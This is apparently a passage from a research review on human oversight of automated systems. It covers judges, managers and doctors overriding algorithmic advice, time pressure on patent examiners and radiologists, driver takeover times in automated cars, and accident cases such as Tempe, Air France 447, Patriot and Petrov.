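The study also used the tool's corrected score as its main standard, so it shows that workers could resist a faulty tool but doesn't show that they could make better decisions than a working one. Workers seem to have benefited from the tool despite its fault. They investigated 58% of the calls that it would have marked "mandatory" before the launch, and 71% afterwards. The share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%, while the overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%.

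A worker may override a score without thinking it was wrong. For example, they may accept that a family is at high risk but close the call because a colleague investigated the same family last month. Records of decisions seldom distinguish this kind of override from a disagreement about risk.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied overrides of a tool that was working as intended in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their data cover 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city on the US east coast. For each defendant, the judge received a recommendation to release or detain, along with two scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing a court date and of a new arrest.

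Judges released 54% of the defendants whom the tool would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released. That is roughly 85 lenient and 100 harsh overrides per 1,000 cases. The outcome is missing for the harsh ones, which are more than half of all overrides, so a simple comparison of judges with the tool is useless. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

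To fill the gap, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which gives judges on the same shift similar defendants on average. The tool would release just over 80% of defendants. Some judges released nearly all of this group, and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% and estimated that 13.8% of the group would miss court or be arrested again if judges released them all.

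That figure is the tool's failure rate when it releases about 80% of defendants. If a judge released the same share and 16% of those released missed court or were arrested again, the judge chose worse than the tool. Repeating the estimate at other cut-offs makes it possible to compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, which separates skill at predicting from a preference for leniency.

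On average, the judges' failure rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Among the defendants judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The estimate for releasing everyone was 14.7%, so the judges, as a group, detained people who posed slightly less risk than those they released.

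The judge in the Wisconsin bail trial did better than a similar tool, largely because the tool was harsher than the judge. A comparison at equal release rates removes that disadvantage. The judges in the larger study also had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions.

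The results hardly changed when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society. With those weights, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. The gap is therefore probably not due to judges pursuing some other aim, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates. The law also allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

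### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool, though they overrode it about as often as the others did, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in this better group. Only a background in police work did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

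The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the tool did not have. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The court records fit those answers. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address and too little on warnings a court officer had added to the file. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant, released before trial, had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

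The researchers then built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the tool. The weaker judges did worse than the models of their decisions, as Goldberg's clinicians had, while the better judges outperformed theirs. This suggests that the better judges' departures from a consistent rule reflected real information.

The choice of reviewer can therefore matter as much as the choice of case to escalate. A bank whose officers varied this much would gain by sending doubtful files only to the few who improved on the software, if those few had time to read them. Identifying those officers is harder, since even with about 610 cases per judge in the court data, the estimates were too imprecise to grade most judges individually. The differences between judges did last, though. After adjustment for chance, judges' results in the first half of their cases had a correlation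 of 0.64 with their results in the second half.

Fear of blame also affects how often judges agree with a tool. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), describing this research in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a judge who follows a recommendation is less exposed to blame if the decision goes wrong.

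In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Afterwards, they went back to normal. The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again barely changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the tool more often but not use it more effectively.

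### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked. The main measure of success was how long new employees stayed, because every firm paid to train them and half of those whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

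The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better rating, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for four jobs, where green is the better rating, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. That is three exceptions, because the yellow was hired over the three remaining greens. Hiring all four yellows over the six greens would have made 24, so the manager's exception rate is 12.5%. The average rate in the real data was 22%.

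Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with 6% to 7% shorter stays, even among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools.

This could be misleading if some managers happened to face weak green applicants, so Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than that yellow, but the difference could be due to chance. The result was clearer for reds hired as exceptions, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer than those reds and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

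The records don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices, hired after a green applicant turned the job down. But the pattern also held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. Managers might also have chosen faster workers even if they would leave sooner. Output per hour was recorded for about a quarter of the hires, and there was no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people, though the estimates were imprecise.

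Like the weaker judges, these managers often overrode without useful information, or misread the information they had. They also had little chance to learn, because other people supervised their recruits. But managers who made many exceptions did worse than those who made few, while the better and weaker judges overruled their tool about equally often, so a bank could not pick its best officers from override rates alone.

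### Medication alerts

Hospitals have a lot of data on override rates because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and excessive doses, and records whether they go ahead anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

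A high override rate may mean that few of the alerts matter, and the high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts may have a similar explanation. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, experts checked 382 alerts against patients' records and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher among other drugs.

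To find out whether overrides are justified, researchers usually ask pharmacists or doctors to compare a sample with the patients' notes and clinical guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. It was fairly high for allergy alerts (63% to 100%) but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interactions. These ranges are so wide that an average would be a poor guide to any particular hospital. Each research team also wrote its own criteria, so some of the variation may come from how reviewers judged the overrides rather than from how doctors responded to the alerts.

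Two of the studies show how little we can learn from an override rate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys, and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers warnings about drug interactions in primary care.

| | Kidney alerts | Interaction alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that doctors overrode | 78% | 60% |
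| Sampled overrides judged appropriate | 29% | 68% |
| Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, if the samples were typical | 55 | 19 |

Override rates for kidney and interaction alerts differ by less than a third, but the rate of inappropriate overrides is almost three times as high for kidney alerts. The interaction sample came from the doctors who overrode most, so it may not be typical. Among the inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, 28.5% put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 16.5% at risk of damage to the heart. All five studies in the review by Poly and colleagues that examined actual harm from drugs reported more of it after inappropriate overrides.

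Doctors who saw more alerts also dismissed a larger share of them. In the kidney study, the 40 prescribers who triggered more than 20 alerts each overrode 90.5%, while the others averaged 70%. Approval fatigue could explain this, but so could a difference in patients, because a specialist who often prescribes these drugs will see more alerts and may know better when to ignore them. The frequent overriders' decisions were slightly less likely to be appropriate, which somewhat supports the fatigue explanation.

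If fatigue is the problem, showing fewer alerts should make doctors take the remaining ones more seriously. The primary-care practices had already screened out many unimportant interaction warnings, and their doctors still overrode 60%. At other hospitals in the review, the override rate for interaction alerts reached 96%. That gap is consistent with a benefit from screening, but the sites also differed in their patients, software and staff. Measuring the effect of screening would require comparing the same hospital before and after it removed alerts, and checking whether doctors caught more of the dangerous prescriptions. A higher acceptance rate alone would not show that doctors were taking alerts more seriously, because removing useless alerts raises the rate even if doctors behave as before.

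Suppose ten of 100 alerts matter, and doctors accept five of those and none of the others, an acceptance rate of 5%. If the hospital removes 80 of the useless alerts and doctors still accept the same five, the rate rises to 25%, but they miss as many dangerous prescriptions as before. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with warnings about allergies, duplicate drugs and drugs outside the hospital's approved list, because doctors had often been right to override them.

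### Patent examiners with less time

The strongest record of what happens when people have less time per case comes from the US Patent Office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman analysed more than a million applications that the office completed between 2001 and 2012. The office sets the hours allowed per application according to the technology and the examiner's grade, so examiners who are promoted get fewer hours for the same work.

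The researchers followed individual examiners from grade to grade. The two columns of hours in the table cover one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex. The last column gives the change in the same examiner's grant rate across all fields.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with grade 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 points |
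| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 points |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 points |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 points |
| 13, with some power to sign decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 points |
| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 points |

Promotion usually comes with experience, and experience itself might make examiners more generous. When Frakes and Wasserman also adjusted for years at the office, the total rise was about 10 points instead of 19. The timing supports an effect of the hours themselves, because grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while an examiner stayed at the same grade. By the ninth year at grade 14, the rate was more than five points lower than when examiners reached that grade.

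Higher pay is an unlikely cause, because examiners also get raises within a grade, with no cut in hours, and their grant rates didn't keep climbing with those raises. Less supervision could explain some of the increase at the last two promotions, which let examiners sign decisions alone, but not the increases at lower grades.

Examiners with fewer hours searched less for earlier inventions themselves. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. To see whether the extra patents were weaker, the researchers checked how applications for the same inventions fared in Europe and Japan, where the offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. After a promotion cut an examiner's hours, the patents they granted were less likely to succeed there. This is good evidence of lower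 quality, although a refusal abroad doesn't prove that the American patent was invalid.

If all the extra grants were mistakes, halving the examiners' time would have lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points, close to the drops of 9 and 18 points among the hurried medical residents. The examiners had hours for each case and the residents only minutes, so even a long deadline can evidently be too short when the work involves searching.

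Patent examiners who are short of time grant too many patents because they must grant any application they can't state a reason to refuse. Without that rule, they might make mistakes in both directions. If a bank required a written justification to approve a loan but only a click to refuse one, hurried officers would probably refuse too many people. The bank can therefore influence which mistakes its officers make under pressure by choosing which decision takes less work.

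Patent offices may also soon have less time per application because they are receiving more of them. Naito reports that Japan's office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the increase to drafting with AI.

### Radiologists' shifts

Hospitals can compare a radiologist's first report on a scan with a later review to see whether errors increase at night or towards the end of a shift. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a 2025 review, cites research in which errors occurred an average of 8.97 hours into a shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. If errors were spread evenly over a 12-hour shift, the average would be six hours, so this suggests that accuracy declines late in the shift. A full analysis would also have to allow for the number and difficulty of the scans radiologists read in each hour.

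Night work seems to make less difference than readers might infer from those figures. In another study that the review cites, the rate of major discrepancies for X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT scans was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight, a difference of one per 10,000 scans. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% by day to 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. That overnight rate is about 50% higher than the daytime rate, but the difference is only eight major discrepancies per 10,000 scans.

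Two smaller studies found no clear effect of time of day. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists through analysis of correction rates in emergency radiology reports* (2025) covers 8,338 reports by 14 junior radiologists. Senior colleagues corrected 25.1% of the daytime reports and 21.9% of the night-time ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.24). *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (2023) found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts in 1,006 X-rays.

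A correction rate of 25% that counts every change to a junior's report isn't comparable with a discrepancy rate of 0.13% that counts only serious disagreements. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) gives a typical everyday error rate of 3% to 5%, but an average of about 30% in studies that looked back at old scans. Hospitals can therefore use each other's rates as benchmarks only if they count errors in the same way. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), consultants disagreed with 14.5% of 993 overnight reports, and in 5.6% of cases the difference would have changed the patient's treatment. Without daytime reports by the same residents, those figures can't show how much of the disagreement was due to working at night.

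These comparisons are also a poor guide to the effect of reading speed, because a night shift changes several things at once. The radiologist may be tired, but may also have a shorter queue, fewer interruptions and a different mix of patients. Hospitals could learn more by imitating the patent study. They could compare each radiologist's readings on days when unusually many scans happened to arrive with those on days when few did, keeping shift length the same. They would use scans that a second reader had checked without knowing how busy the first had been.

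## Short-notice handovers: driving simulators and accident investigations

A driver whose car hands back control may have only a few seconds to notice the signal, understand the traffic, choose between braking and steering, and act. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 31 metres in each of those seconds. A loan officer goes through similar steps with an escalated file, but the file doesn't change while the officer thinks. Even a radiologist near the end of a long shift can look at a scan twice.

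The driver may also have been idle until then. In a car with partial automation (Level 2), the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. By then the car has met a situation it can't handle, and the driver may not know what is in the next lane.

### How long drivers take

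*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Take-over time ran from the takeover request, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

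Many of the studies changed one condition at a time, which shows what speeds drivers up or slows them down.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long warning instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 seconds |
| A visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 second |
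| A request with sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

(The last row rests on five or fewer studies.)

Drivers given a long warning take longer to resume control, mainly because they have time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. A fast takeover may be a bad sign, since several studies found quick responses that involved violent braking or steering.

The average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for someone who gets a takeover request once a year. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under more than one condition, so many of them had practised. The averages also leave out people who never responded. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a shorter average, 1.14 seconds, for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, but people testing a car presumably watch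 the road more closely than someone reading a book.

### A time budget at motorway speed

Researchers call the time between the request and the hazard the time budget. Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 metres per second) issues a request because a broken-down vehicle blocks its lane. Let *T* be the time budget, *v* the speed and *a* the rate at which the brakes slow the car. The car stops in time if the driver starts braking within

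*T* − *v* / (2*a*)

seconds of the request. Hard braking takes off about 7 metres per second every second on a dry road and perhaps 4 on a wet one. Braking therefore uses up 2.2 seconds of the budget in the dry and 3.8 in the wet.

| Warning | Distance to the obstacle | Latest start of braking, dry road | Latest start of braking, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 122 m | 1.8 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
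| 5 seconds | 153 m | 2.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 214 m | 4.8 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 244 m | 5.8 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 306 m | 7.8 seconds | 6.2 seconds |

A driver who needs the average 2.72 seconds to take over has just enough time to stop on a dry road after a five-second warning. If holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds, the same driver needs about 6.3 seconds of warning on a dry road and almost 8 on a wet one. Steering around the obstacle can take less room than stopping, but the driver first has to check that the next lane is clear.

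Average response times also don't show how many drivers respond too late. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues review, young drivers in heavy traffic at 120 km/h had seven seconds of warning. They took 3.52 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.17. They had to start braking hard within 4.6 seconds to stop in their own lane. If their times followed a bell curve, about one driver in six would have started too late.

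Experiments often give drivers seven seconds to take over. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, describes a simulator study that used this interval at 100 km/h. But Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers given seven seconds poorly understood the traffic around them, and another study in which researchers judged seven seconds too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

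Longer warnings help because drivers use only a little of the extra time to take over. In a 2024 experiment at 60 km/h, also covered by the review, drivers given warnings of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds to take over, so the time they had left rose from less than a second to almost 12. With a very long warning, though, a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and go back to the film.

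Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. They calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, from the warning times that earlier studies recommended. Those recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers disagreed about what counts as a good takeover.

### Hands on the wheel and driving well again

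Takeover time ends when the driver first acts. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) used data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway to measure how steadily they steered after that. The automation switched off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane, which is more than a kilometre at 70 mph. They steered more steadily when they could predict the switch, although the difference appeared only after about ten seconds.

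Unsteady steering doesn't necessarily cause a crash. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) counted collisions instead. Their participants read a scrolling text while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h behind another vehicle. That vehicle then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car, and the participants had eight seconds to respond. Two faster cars were approaching from behind in the left lane, and after three seconds the first was in the blind spot.

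Of 113 drivers, 50 crashed. Eight seconds was enough time to stop if the driver braked hard within the first 5.8 seconds. Most of those who crashed hit the first overtaking car rather than the obstacle, so they had evidently reacted in time but made the wrong move. Of the other 63, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass. The drivers who avoided a collision also recalled more accurately which vehicles had been around them.

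The 44% crash rate doesn't apply to takeovers in general, because Schnebelen and colleagues chose a scenario that had split an earlier group of drivers roughly in half. They also tried to predict who would crash from driving experience and tests of memory, attention and coordination. Always guessing "no crash" would have been right 56% of the time, and their best model was right about 71% of the time, which is hardly accurate enough for a car maker to decide who may read at the wheel.

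Evidence from real roads is newer. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers from recordings from Level 2 systems. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still gaining on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before.

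Braking takes a while to help because the time to collision keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough. If the gap is 45 metres and closing at 15 metres per second, the time to collision is three seconds. It starts to rise only when the driver slows the car, relative to the one in front, by more than 15² / 45, or 5 metres per second every second, which is hard braking. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

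These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many chose when to take over, so they had an easier task than someone interrupted while reading. Wang and Zhou compared takeovers with similar approaches in which the automation stayed on, but only to find what makes a takeover more likely, so their results can't show whether the takeovers prevented crashes. They do show that a handover continues after the person takes control.

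Sometimes a car issues no takeover request at all. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash on a Chinese motorway exit in October 2022. The car entered the curve without slowing, its driver assistance switched off without warning, and the driver reacted only just before hitting the guardrail. The researchers then drove two Level 2 cars at sharp curves and stationary obstacles on a test track. Neither car issued a takeover request in any test, although they sometimes gave other warnings.

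### Tempe, 2018

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, had been driving itself for 19 minutes, on its second lap of a fixed route. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras. The time of the alert comes from the article *Blind Spot*.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
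| About 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Also classes her as an unknown object and a cyclist; fails to predict her path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent; design rules out emergency braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | No emergency braking | Looks up |
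| 0.2 | Sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages in response to the steering | Starts to steer left |

The alert came after the operator had already looked up, so it didn't help. By then the system had been tracking the pedestrian for more than four seconds, and its classification of her had kept changing. Those changes were a sign of uncertainty that could have triggered an earlier alert. By the motorway formula, an alert at first detection would have left the operator roughly four seconds to start braking hard. But alerts for every object that was hard to classify might have gone off all day, and the operator might have learned to ignore them.

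At 1.2 seconds before impact, no person could have reacted and stopped the car. Full braking by the software would still have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 11 mph, if the brakes had taken full effect at once. Uber designed the software not to brake hard merely to soften a crash, and relied on the operator instead. *Blind Spot* reports that developers had disabled emergency manoeuvres because they behaved erratically. Uber also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving.

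The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage, and it had removed the second operator from each car. The NTSB listed the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further contributing factors.

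The NTSB calls long periods of looking away "a typical effect of automation complacency". If so, Uber could have expected some operators to do it, and a replacement operator might well have done the same.

### Air France 447, 2009

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

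The French accident bureau, the BEA, published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). According to AVweb's summary, *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Their control inputs took the aircraft outside its safe limits less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, before the captain returned. A stall warning, which means the wings are losing lift, sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew did not recognise the stall. All 228 people on board died when the aircraft hit the sea, less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

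The crew had far more time than a driver and no obstacle to avoid, but they struggled to understand what had gone wrong. The cockpit displays showed that the autopilot had disconnected but did not clearly show that the airspeed readings disagreed. Later, when the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected it as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again when a copilot lowered the nose, which made this correct action seem like a mistake.

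The BEA attributed the excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock at the disconnection, according to FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*. It also blamed a lack of training. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot normally flies the plane there. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) lists the blocked probes first among the causes and the copilots' inputs second.

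Unusually, this case can be compared with successful handovers. The BEA reviewed more than a dozen earlier flights in which similar Airbuses had lost reliable airspeed readings at high altitude. All of those crews kept control, though few of them followed the official procedure closely either. The failure to follow the procedure therefore explains less than it seems to when the accident is considered alone.

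### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to an inquiry summary published by the British Ministry of Defence in 2004, the Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that a missile designed to home in on radars was coming straight at them. They checked for the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

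In this case the software misclassified the aircraft and gave no indication of uncertainty. Its rules for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world, so a friendly jet descending to land could match them. The crew also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace, and the Tornado's identification system had probably failed. The inquiry criticised all of this, along with training that had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. It noted that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

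On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after operators mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. In 2005, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust the software, and it recommended more human oversight. To help, that oversight would have had to include better information, because a person who sees only a missile symbol has little reason to hold fire for a minute.

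### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that used satellites to detect missile launches. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The usual explanation is that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

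Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He thought an American first strike would surely have involved more than five missiles, the satellite system was new and he knew its weaknesses, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The Patriot crew had no comparable second source and had learned to trust their equipment. Petrov also had minutes to think, and could wait for the radars to confirm or contradict the satellites.

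Much of this account comes from interviews Petrov gave from the 1990s onward. The details vary, including how long he had. He said he had been far from certain. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would have had other evidence to consider, so nobody can say whether a different report from him would have led to war. If the five missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have produced a disastrous mistake.

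### What accident reports can show

Investigators almost always start from a disaster, so their reports can't show how often handovers fail. Suppose two car makers each have ten fatal handovers, the first out of 1,000 attempts and the second out of 100,000. Their accident reports could be identical, though the first maker's handovers are 100 times as likely to be fatal. Petrov's case has the opposite bias, because it became famous for his being right. There is no list of the officers who wrongly dismissed an alarm or passed on a false one that somebody else caught.

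The same problem makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose eight of the ten drivers in fatal handovers had been looking at a phone. Distraction would explain much less about the deaths if eight in ten drivers in uneventful handovers had also been looking at a phone than if few had. An investigator who examines only crashes can't tell which was the case.

Hindsight also makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. Readers already know that the object in the road at Tempe was a pedestrian and that Air France 447 was stalling. They can then mistake the order in which a report lists causes for a measure of blame. The BEA's reports are especially unsuited to that reading, because the BEA investigates only to make flying safer. A factor that somebody can fix deserves attention in such a report even if it contributed little.

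These reports are good at establishing a sequence of events. The Tempe data alone prove that a system can track a hazard for several seconds and still alert the person too late to help. That is enough reason for a designer to check whether another system could do the same.

Simulators have almost the opposite strengths to accident investigations. Researchers can count every attempt and control the warning, but nobody can die, and the volunteers are often young. The 41 participants in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) came from a university and were 23 years old on average. Conclusions supported by both kinds of evidence are therefore more convincing than those supported by only one.

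In both the simulator studies and the accidents, understanding the situation was harder than moving the controls. Most of the simulator drivers who crashed had acted in time but steered into another car, and the Air France copilots acted at once but didn't recognise the stall. Practice also seems to help. Simulator drivers were a second faster the second time, while the copilots had never trained for the task they suddenly had to do. Distraction was a problem in both settings, and the Tempe crash also provides evidence about how people behave after many uneventful hours with a machine, which hour-long experiments can't measure well.

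### Stopping before asking

A designer can avoid the short deadline by having the machine make the situation safe before it involves a person. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simple version, used in a simulator study where some drivers were allowed to sleep. The car raised the seat, sounded an alarm and gave the driver 30 seconds to take over. If the driver didn't, the car stopped, so falling asleep again would not have left it uncontrolled.

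Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, have nobody at the wheel to alert. When a car can't work out how to continue, it can stop and send a question to a remote worker, for example about whether a lane is closed. The worker looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a route, but the software still does the driving. A stopped car that waits 30 seconds for an answer delays its passenger, whereas a car that hands over control at motorway speed would travel almost a kilometre in that time.

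Stopping can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by another company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom a human driver had just knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision, so it then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. The manoeuvre was meant to reduce risk but caused further injury. A car can also cause harm by stopping in a fast lane or in front of a fire engine.

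Remote help can also run short. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars requested confirmation at the dark junctions at the same time. Waymo said the requests formed a backlog and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The bank also faces a backlog when applications surge.

The method also depends on the machine detecting its difficulty early enough to stop. At 110 km/h on a dry road, a car needs at least 2.2 seconds of warning to stop, even if it brakes hard at once, and a gentle stop needs much more. The Uber car detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds ahead, too late for anyone to stop it. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a Patriot crew that holds fire may give a real missile time to arrive.
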